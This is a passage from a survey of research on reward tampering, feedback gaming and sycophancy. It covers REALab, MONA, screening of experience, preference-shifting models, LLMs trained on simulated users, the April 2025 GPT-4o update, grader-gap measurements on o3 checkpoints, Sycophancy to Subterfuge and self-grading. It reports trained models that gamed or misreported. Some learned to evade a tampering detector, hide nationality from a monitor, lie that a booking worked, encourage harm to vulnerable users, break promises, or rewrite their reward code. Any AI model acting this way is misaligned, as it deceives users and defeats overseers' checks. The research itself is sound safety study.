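Researchers at DeepMind began to test such ideas on neural networks in *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a simulated 3D world without a protected reward channel. All feedback reaches the agent through pairs of blocks on the floor, and the distance between the blocks in a pair encodes a number. The agent can push or carry the blocks like any other object. Moving one block of a pair falsifies the next reading, and moving the other falsifies every reading from then on.

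In the main task, Unlock Door, small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples, open the door by standing on a sensor, and take the large apple last. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning went straight to the blocks, carried them off and ignored the apples.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested a two-part remedy in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. First, the supervisor rates how good an action is, counting its long-term consequences, instead of reporting the reward at each step. The agent then only needs to choose the action with the highest rating, without looking ahead. Second, the feedback is decoupled from the agent's behaviour. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks for a rating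 of the other.

An example shows what the second part does. Suppose the agent can work, which the supervisor rates 1, or tamper, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives. The agent currently does each half the time. If it always asks the supervisor to rate the action it takes, working gets 1 and tampering gets 10. If it asks about a separately drawn action instead, half of all ratings include the extra 10, whichever action they are for. Working then averages 1 + 5 = 6 and tampering averages 0 + 5 = 5, so the agent learns to favour working by the correct margin of 1.

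Uesato and colleagues prove this for any corruption that adds the same amount to the rating of every action. They tested two versions, one based on Q-learning and one on policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
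|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The best decoupled agent disturbed the blocks no more often than an agent that had nothing to gain from them, and its return was about 7% lower. But an approval agent achieves most of the improvement over ordinary learning even without decoupling, because it doesn't plan ahead and so tampers only when its search for apples takes it next to a block. Decoupling removes most of the remaining tampering.

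Penalizing tampering can teach an agent to evade detection. The tampering detector fired in 98% of episodes when tested on an agent that had no part in the detector's training. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Each figure averages only two training runs, and the experiment favored the approval agents. Their ratings came from a network that had already learned the task through a secure channel, so the supervisor was close to ideal. A human supervisor would have to judge the long-term value of actions the agent never takes. The proof also fails when an action specifically raises its own rating. For example, an agent that persuades its supervisor to like persuasion gets a higher rating whenever it asks about persuasion. Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption too strong for many real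 settings, and REALab does not fully satisfy it.

### Foresight from the overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, applied approval without lookahead to language models. The name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA chooses the action at step i that maximises

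rᵢ (immediate reward) + Aᵢ (approval)

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The feedback still concerns the action that the agent takes, so MONA does not decouple anything. It cuts the path from the present action through later states to later rewards. An agent then has no incentive to prepare a trick that pays off at a later step, even if the overseer could never detect the trick. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present action.

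In each experiment, both methods received identical feedback. They differed only in whether rewards from later steps could reinforce earlier ones.

| Task | What ordinary learning produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a programming problem, then code that passes them | Correct but trivial tests, and poor code that passes | A lower measured reward, but better code by hidden tests |
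| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Summaries that encode the nationality | Decisions that don't depend on nationality |
| Push one of two boxes into a hole that a camera watches | Blocks the camera and pushes in both boxes | Pushes in one box |

The first two tasks used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the third was a small gridworld. In the loan task, the experimenters built the data so that an applicant's cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality did so every time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. MONA scored about as well as possible without knowing the applicant's nationality, and ordinary learning scored higher, although the penalties were close to zero for both.

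In its summaries, the model described a Welsh applicant who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 a year as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, and an English applicant with the same figures as having very little disposable income. When the experimenters changed only the nationality in the applications, ordinary learning's performance fell sharply, while MONA's did not change.

The protection depends on the overseer judging an action before seeing its results. Farquhar and colleagues also tried computing the approval score by passing each summary to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and checking the resulting decision. The agent soon learned again to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, because the tone now raised its approval score.

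Because of this restriction, MONA can learn only strategies whose value the overseer recognises in advance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder, and an overseer would probably have taught a MONA agent not to play it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval measures how well an expert would do from the resulting situation, MONA does at least as well as the expert. It is uncertain how much better it could do in practice. In the box task, when approval was noisier, the agent had to look several steps ahead to succeed at all, but it blocked the camera when it looked too far ahead. In early 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose tricks developers could still mostly find and fix.

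MONA also does not prevent tricks that need only one step. In the programming task, an agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Designers have to make the steps small enough for an overseer to judge each one accurately.

### Screening experience before learning from it

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned current-reward optimisation into a working algorithm. It treats every new piece of experience as a proposed change to the agent, and asks whether the agent's present values favour that change. The procedure has four steps:

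1. The agent takes an action and compares the reward it receives with the prediction of its own reward model. If they are close, it learns from the experience as usual.
2. If they differ, it makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without.
3. It predicts how each copy would behave and scores both with its present reward model and its present estimate of long-term value.
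4. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well.

In one version of rocks and diamonds, a switch changes the reward for a rock from −1 to +10. An ordinary learner discovers this and starts collecting rocks. The screened agent predicts that learning from the +10 reward would make it collect rocks too. Its current reward model gives that behavior a low score, so the agent discards the experience.

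Opryshko and colleagues compared the method with an ordinary learner, an "Oracle" that learned from the true reward, and an agent that stopped learning before it met the exploit. They used four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten training runs for each. The ordinary learners hacked their rewards. The screened agents performed about as well as the Oracle in all seven tasks, and on the robots they clearly outperformed the agent that stopped learning early. Training the screened agents on the robot tasks took between 1.8 and 4.2 times as long as ordinary learning, with the largest increase being from 65 minutes to 272.

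Opryshko and colleagues found that a simpler method, freezing the reward model after its initial training and dropping the screening, did nearly as well. The agent matched the Oracle in five of the seven tasks. Only one of the other two tasks allows a fair comparison. It is a gridworld where the shortest path crosses a square that reduces reward only while a supervisor is present. Without screening, nine of ten runs there did worse than the worst Oracle run. The evidence that screening itself is necessary therefore comes mainly from one small task.

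The method needs initial experience that is free of exploits, so that the first reward model reflects the intended task. For the gridworlds, the experimenters collected this experience in copies without the exploit. For the robots, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the exploit. In the gridworld where the experimenters tested the method without such data, it did no better than ordinary learning.

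One gridworld also confirms the point about belief-based rewards. In it, a bucket on the agent's head makes every square look like a watered tomato plant. The method resisted this only when the experimenters gave it a world model that tracked the real plants.

Screening shares the main weakness of agents that protect their present goals. If a genuine correction from the user would make the agent worse by its present standard, the rule would reject it just as it rejects an exploit. None of the seven tasks included a user with a good reason to change the reward.

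### When the reward function itself is wrong

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to collect the same boosts repeatedly instead of following the track. The game gave points for boosts, so the agent did not need to tamper with anything. Opryshko and colleagues use this case to mark the limit of their method, since screening accepts whatever helps the agent collect more boosts once the reward model has learned to reward them. Current-reward optimisation would also keep the boat circling, and so would MONA if its overseer thought boosts were the point of the game. Everitt and Hutter likewise say that their designs leave open how to specify a good reward function.

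These designs also remove only the incentives that training creates. A language model may have picked up other motives earlier, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that it could pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning does not encourage.

Some designs make a wrong reward easier to repair than others. Everitt and Hutter suggest an agent that infers the intended reward but ignores possible changes to how it makes that inference. The agent can plan for what its user might want, and it has no reason to stop the user from replacing its learning process. If the inference goes wrong, the user can substitute a process that returns whatever reward function the user has installed. The user must still notice the error, which is easy when a boat goes in circles but much harder when a loan summary's tone is biased.

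## When the reward is learned from people whose preferences can be changed

An agent that treats its user's intended reward function as a hidden fact assumes that the function exists before it asks. But asking people what they want can create a preference as well as reveal one, as Armstrong points out in the discussion under *Reward function learning*.

Suppose a household robot asks its owner whether to turn the spare room into a study or a gym. The robot would get the same answer, "gym", from an owner who has wanted one for years, an owner who realises only on thinking about it that they never sit at a desk, and an owner who had never considered a gym and wants one now because the robot suggested it.

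Armstrong considers creating new preferences essential, because people's existing ones are too messy, contradictory and incomplete to guide an agent. But creating preferences also gives an agent a way to manipulate people, and Armstrong sees no clear line between manipulating someone and helping them sort out what they want.

### A learner that does not predict its own influence

The reader who had proposed separating value learning from action replied that new preferences do no harm if the agent never forecasts them. The agent would act on its best current guess about what people want and accept whatever changes they make. It would ask the questions whose answers it expects to improve its decisions most (those with the highest value of information). Because its estimates would obey conservation of expected evidence, it could never expect a series of questions to make any outcome look better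 on average, so it would have no reason to ask leading questions.

Armstrong offered a counterexample in which some series of questions would end with a person agreeing to a lobotomy and a life of drugged pleasure. Those answers would settle what the agent should do from then on, so an agent that seeks valuable information would look for the questions that produce them.

The commenter replied that an answer the agent can already predict gives it no information. If the agent thinks people almost certainly don't want lobotomies, it gains little by asking. If it is unsure, people would want it to ask before acting. If it is wrongly confident that they do want lobotomies, the design has already failed, and the commenter accepted that preventing such errors is the main challenge. Armstrong thinks the problem comes from programming "ask a human" as an endorsement, because the agent can then gain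 from an answer it already expects.

The commenter is right about an agent that plans with such beliefs. Suppose the household robot will get a reward of 0.95 if its owner says "cook" and 0.45 if its owner says "wash". The owner answers "cook" to a neutral question half the time and to a leading question 90% of the time. If the robot believes both questions are equally likely to get either answer, it values each at 0.7 and has no reason to prefer the leading one.

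But training can favour the leading question even if the robot makes no forecast. Suppose the robot tries both wordings and training reinforces the one with the higher average reward. That is the leading question, which averages 0.9 compared with 0.7 for the neutral one. A robot that asks a leading question by chance will also misread the answer, because it will mistake a preference it has just created for one the person already had.

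### A reward function that moves

Carroll and colleagues built a model in which there is no fixed preference to discover. At each step, the situation consists of a state of the outside world, s, and a state of the person, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how they evaluate things. An action a can change both:

P(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, which can score any step, including steps at which the person was in a different state of mind. For example, a sober person can have a view about how a friend should treat them when they are drunk. Including θ in the state therefore doesn't settle what the agent should maximise, because the designer still has to choose which R_θ scores each step.

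In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob is a believer at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. His two reward functions disagree about both actions:

| Who is judging | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and there are three steps. If the system does nothing throughout, he stays as he is and rates it 10 each time, totalling 30. If the system shows him conspiracy theories throughout, he rates it −100 at the first step and 100 at each of the next two, totalling 100. A system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him. With only two steps it would leave him alone, since converting him would earn 0 and doing nothing would earn 20.

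Evaluating the actions with a different reward function changes the result. Converting Bob is worth −300 under his initial reward function, while doing nothing is worth 30. Converting him is worth 300 under his final reward function, and would be worthwhile even if there were only one step.

A defender of the first rule could say that if the numbers are right, converting Bob is best because he gains more than he loses. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes his two selves rate on a common scale. Natural Bob could protect himself by giving a more negative first rating the longer the episode lasts, but the believer could respond by raising his own ratings, and the two would keep adjusting their ratings forever.

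### Manipulation or excessive caution

Carroll and colleagues apply their eight scoring rules, or objectives, to several such examples. In one, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. His assistant can push him into it or leave him alone. In another, a recommender can show news or clickbait. Clickbait gets higher rewards at first but leaves users disillusioned, and they then give lower rewards.

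| Objective | What it maximises | Bob | Derek | Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Each step, by the person's reward function at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | All steps, by the last reward function | Converts him | Pushes him until the last step | News |
| Initial | All steps, by the first reward function | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Clickbait |
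| Natural shifts | Each step, by the reward function he would have had if the system did nothing | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Real-time reward, without altering how preferences would have developed | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| Myopic | Only the next step, by the present reward function | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Clickbait |
| Privileged | All steps, by one reward function the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
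| Unambiguous improvement | An efficient policy that no reward function rates below doing nothing | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

Only the constrained objective and unambiguous improvement avoid bad influence in all three cases, always by choosing the default action. This caution can also be a fault, as when an AI trainer could nudge Diana to exercise while she is tired and scrolling on her phone. She dislikes nudges when she is tired but is glad of them once she is energised. Carroll and colleagues give her the same numbers as Bob, so an objective that stops an AI from steering Bob towards conspiracy theories also stops it from nudging Diana to exercise. To treat the two cases differently, a designer has to judge which influence is legitimate, because the mathematics does not determine this.

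Changing how far ahead the system plans does not solve the problem in general either. Planning further ahead makes more kinds of influence possible and gives the system more time to gain reward from them, as with Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove that if a single irreversible change of preferences would raise the long-run average reward, a system that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will cause that change. But planning further ahead can also reveal bad consequences that a short-sighted system would miss. For example, a system that plans only one step ahead always shows clickbait to a user who still trusts it.

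These are toy cases, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the system has full information about every reward function and how each one changes. They argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the objectives still conflict even with full information.

### Language models trained on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a language model learns when some of its users reward harmful replies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. A second language model played the user and rated replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model towards the first group and away from the second, then repeated the cycle with the new model.

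They used four settings. At first, all the simulated users were "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win good ratings from them:

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful desire | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a ticket with a broken tool | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to cast doubt on the trip |
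| Advice on a risky choice | The user taking the risk and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

In one therapy chat, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wanted to sell medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets. The model praised the plan and compared it to a temporary loan.

Williams and colleagues then mixed gameable and other users in the therapy setting. Notes in the prompt described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

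The notes made the groups easy to tell apart, so the experimenters also tried other cues. In one version, the groups differed only in their favourite colour. The model learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than with the original notes. In another version, both groups were equally common and began with identical messages, so the model could distinguish them only through conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

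These results also test the claim that a learner that doesn't forecast has no motive to manipulate. In the basic therapy setting, each conversation ended after a single reply, so the model had no later step to plan for. The training method reinforced replies that had earned high ratings. Within a few rounds, random sampling turned up harmful replies that did so, although the model had almost never produced such replies before.

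Countermeasures only partly worked. Mixing in safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model moved from lying to subtler attempts to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, often showed no change after the harmful training.

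Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming rather than feedback tampering, because the model mostly exploited flaws in how users rated it without changing what they wanted in any lasting way. The agent that consults the fool in the rocks and diamonds world is a closer parallel to this behavior than Bob is. In the risky-advice setting, the model did change users' behavior, but only because the experimenters had made harmful choices lead to good experiences, a setup they acknowledge is unrealistic.

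The experimenters also wrote the prompts that made some users gameable, so the results show what behavior training can produce, but not how often it would arise with real people. They saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. All of these models are now old and small, and later research has mostly measured sycophancy, a milder form of the problem, in larger models and their training data.

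### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

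The update looked good in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. The user trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped train the model.

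Two days after the rollout, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, says ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. In it, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help where flattery eventually annoys people, as clickbait does, but not where people come to like it. Carroll and colleagues' result suggests that the change could make things worse in that case.

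OpenAI also decided to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. It called its explanation an early assessment and did not say how much each change had contributed. The case shows that ratings can help shift what a company optimises, but it doesn't isolate their effect or give evidence that the model changed what its users wanted.

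### How much flattery comes from feedback

Language models flatter people much more than humans do. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that 11 models protected a user's self-image 45 percentage points more than humans did. The models also supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases.

A common explanation is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers fit a reward model to people's choices between answers, and then train the language model to score well on it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the conditions under which this increases agreement with false beliefs. In the idealised case, training changes the probability of answer y to prompt x as follows:

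new P(y | x) ∝ old P(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y))

The learned reward is r, and the strength of the optimisation is β. For a given prompt, optimisation increases agreement with the user exactly when the average of exp(β × r) is higher for answers that agree with the user than for answers that correct them.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake half the time, agreeing gets a reward of 1, correcting gets 0, and β is 1. After training, the model agrees 73% of the time. If the rewards were swapped, it would agree 27% of the time. A model that initially agreed only 1% of the time would rise to just 2.7%, so training on biased ratings does the most damage where the model was already evenly split between agreeing and correcting. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can also outweigh corrections that have a higher average reward.

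Shapira and colleagues found that agreement often received a higher reward than disagreement in their experiments. They propose penalising agreement in the reward just enough to stop it from increasing.

Whether the effect matters in practice depends on which answers real raters prefer. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked three public datasets of human choices. They subtracted how often the preferred answer was less agreeable than its rival from how often it was more agreeable:

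| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Mistaken moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is for agreement with correct claims. But visitors to Chatbot Arena, an open website for comparing models, strongly favoured agreement with mistaken moral claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured correction. The danger depends heavily on who the raters are and what they are asked to judge.

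The problem remains when an AI judge replaces people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided corrections even when the user was factually wrong. Small models trained to satisfy these instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, versus 36.9% for models trained to favour the opposite values. The gap is small, even though the experimenters had picked values likely to produce one. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effects went in both directions.

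Other evidence suggests that most sycophancy is present before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on successive versions of three open models. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from ordinary text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be afterward. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In one model, agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during a later stage that rewards verifiably correct answers and uses no human ratings.

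This is consistent with Shapira and colleagues, whose condition allows training to increase or decrease agreement, but it is evidence against treating human ratings as the main source of sycophancy in these models. It is weaker evidence about systems like the April version of GPT-4o, whose ratings came directly from their own users.

A model can also adapt its flattery to a person without being trained on that person's ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a paragraph about a fictional user just before that user's question. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by between 0.3 and 21.4 points, with an average of 7. A paragraph about somebody else made little difference.

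Flattery may change people in turn. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which people who talked to sycophantic models developed more extreme attitudes and became more overconfident. If those people's ratings then trained the next model, the cycle would resemble Bob's. The studies of training data and model versions did not follow real users through such a cycle, and Williams and colleagues simulated their users.

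## Reward-seeking and reward tampering in language models

Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated users' ratings, and it learned to give harmful replies. The chatbot did not need to have good ratings as a goal for this to happen, because training reinforced whatever replies received them. By contrast, the agents in the formal work predict how much reward each plan will bring and choose the best plan, even if it interferes with the reward signal. Researchers disagree about whether training turns language models into agents that plan this way.

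### The case that an advanced agent would take control of its reward

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 according to how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards by the number the box displays or by the number the camera sees. The two numbers have always been equal, so the agent's data fit both explanations.

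The argument has six premises:

1. An advanced agent can think of explanations for what it observes at least as well as a person can.
2. When it is unsure, it understands what it could gain and lose by learning more, and acts on that understanding.
3. It has no strong built-in preference for the explanation its designers had in mind over the one about the physical signal.
4. An experiment to separate the two explanations costs little, whichever is true.
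5. If no theoretical argument rules an outcome out, an agent with enough available actions can probably bring it about.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any game that it is possible to win.

The first four premises imply that the agent thinks of both explanations, takes both seriously and tests them. It could hold a piece of paper with a 1 on it between the box and the camera. If its reward rises to 1, it learns that the reward depends on what the camera sees, and its best strategy is then to control the camera's view for as long as possible. The last two premises imply that it would probably succeed and that people could not stop it. Some small risk of interruption would always remain, so the agent would keep putting more resources into protecting its reward, competing with people who need those resources.

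Designers can avoid the third premise by treating the intended reward as a hidden fact and telling the agent that the signal is only evidence of it. But all six premises assume an agent that plans towards whatever it believes produces its reward.

### The case that reward only shapes habits

The alignment researcher Alex Turner rejected this presupposition in the 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's parameters after each action roughly as follows:

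change in parameters ∝ (r − b) × ∇ log π(a | h)

Here r is the reward for action a, b is a running average of recent rewards, and the last factor is the direction of change that makes action a more likely after history h. The reward only sets the size and sign of the adjustment. The network does not need to represent r, and Turner proposed replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to make this clear.

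Suppose a household robot's owner presses a button on the robot whenever it cooks well. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led the robot to cook. If the robot never presses the button itself during training, then training doesn't strengthen button-pressing, even though pressing the button would bring more reward than cooking.

In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner defends the essay but withdraws one of its arguments. He had argued that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system began seeking it early in training, when it would not yet know what reward was. People similarly come to value their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. But a language model is trained on text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, so it may have thoughts about reward from the start, and reinforcement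 learning could strengthen those thoughts. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously.

Turner also denies that everyday cheating by language models refutes the essay. A model that writes the expected test answers into its code has exploited a loose specification, which requires no interest in the reward signal. One reader of the post partly disagrees, arguing that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did want to "solve the task" in some weak sense, and that it understood the task as something closer to what earned reward than to what people intended.

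Both sides agree that training will reinforce tampering that an agent stumbles on, as when the agent in Everitt and Hutter's gridworld accidentally crosses the rock square. They disagree about tampering that an agent has never tried. The agent that Cohen and colleagues describe would work out that tampering was possible and do it, while the one Turner describes would carry on with its habits. Researchers can therefore get some evidence by giving a model new information about what earns reward, without rewarding it for anything, and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

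### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues ran such a test at Apollo Research and OpenAI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as a reward model in training or a monitor in deployment.

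A model that serves the grader and a model that serves its developers behave identically as long as the two want the same thing. The method therefore sets them against each other:

1. The experimenters generate documents that look like news articles, textbooks and papers. These state, for example, that the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the Python language) while OpenAI's leadership prefers for-loops.
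2. They generate a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They train one copy of the model on each set.
4. They give both copies the same coding tasks and compare the results.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, defines the result as

grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite

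where f is a feature such as list comprehensions, and the rival authority always prefers whatever the grader does not. If one copy uses comprehensions in 70% of cases and the other in 20%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the rival would have a negative gap.

The rival is needed because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users shared it and write comprehensions to please them. The experimenters put the information in training documents rather than the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve a strange claim in its prompt or recognise it as a test.

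They applied the method to several checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from an o3 training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. Gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and a fictional EU regulation, changed much less. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general.

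Another set of documents concerned honesty. In the task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a restricted tool, but cannot finish the job without it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy had learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates, with about 300 samples behind each figure:

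| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, and learning that the grader favored task completion changed this little. Learning that the grader favored honesty made the model mostly honest, even though its developers supposedly wanted the opposite. A second evaluation, about falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

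To check that the gap measures what it should, the experimenters tried the method on models with known dispositions. On one coding feature, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A version of Kimi K2.5 that Redwood had also trained to cheat changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had absorbed the cheating less deeply. The team had trained three other models to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On a set of short Python tasks, each sided most with the authority it had been trained to please.

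The late checkpoint often stated its choice explicitly in its reasoning. In one case, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. Højmark and colleagues chose such transcripts because they were striking, but they also measured the behaviour in targeted evaluations. There, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy one in 39–42%, so counting only stated reasoning would miss some of the behaviour.

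These results are evidence against the view that training gives a model only habits. The documents changed the model's behavior by changing its beliefs, without any reward for the change. But following a grader's supposed preferences about code is very different from seizing control of a reward signal. The definition also does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other aim, so Turner's claim about what models *primarily* pursue remains open.

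The measurement has other limits. The checkpoints are old and had no safety training, so the numbers do not measure the behaviour of o3 as OpenAI released it. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations. Some models also recognised the contrast between grader and user as a test, and GPT-5.5 responded by submitting the code that users were supposed to prefer. A small gap in a more recent model might therefore mean only that the model recognised the test.

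Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a training-course project by a participant who posts as vigji, repeated the procedure on Olmo 3 and found no such effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. One project on a different model cannot overturn the o3 result, but it makes the result harder to generalise from.

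### From flattery to the reward code

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) was the first well-known attempt to elicit reward tampering from a language model. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks in which dishonesty earned progressively more reward. At first, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views or overrating a user's poem, and later by altering a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. The researchers then put the model in a situation it had not been trained on, where it could see and edit a copy of the code that computed its reward.

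Turner counted 8 trials out of about 33,000 in which the model rewrote the reward function. A version that had not gone through the series never tried to do so in 100,000 trials. Training the model to stop its earlier flattery made the later tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

The flattery was only gaming, because the model left the scoring alone. Editing the reward code is reward-function tampering in the full sense, and the model had never received reward for it. Turner reads the count as support for the 2022 essay, since the model hardly ever took an opportunity it could plainly see. That is a fair reading of how strongly the model pursued reward. But the comparison with the untrained version shows that habits of small-scale cheating can extend to the reward code, which a pure habit theory would not predict unless the habits were quite general. The model is also several generations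 old, and the experimenters designed the series to encourage this behaviour.

### Models that award their own grades

Some training methods use a model's own judgement of its output. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, ask what happens if that judgement becomes the reward. They first prove a simple lemma. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, honest work earns at most r_task on average, where r_task is below 1, and an action that guarantees an observed reward of 1 is always available. Whatever the agent does now, it can manipulate its reward from the next step on, so honest work brings no later advantage. Manipulating immediately therefore gains at least

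1 − r_task

If honest work earns at most 0.8, for example, manipulation is better by at least 0.2, however heavily the agent discounts the future.

They then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news stories in one sentence. In the first condition, the model received an external score as its reward. In the second, it also graded itself, but its grade did not affect the reward. In the third, its own grade was the reward.

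When Llama's own grades determined its reward for summaries, the reward climbed to about 0.95 while the quality of the summaries stayed near 0.05. With external scoring, quality was about 0.20. The models' grades for their own work exceeded their true scores by about 0.92 on summaries, but by only about 0.20 on film reviews, where a right answer is easier to recognise. Mistral still got about 75% of its sums right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn a task and exploit the grading at the same time.

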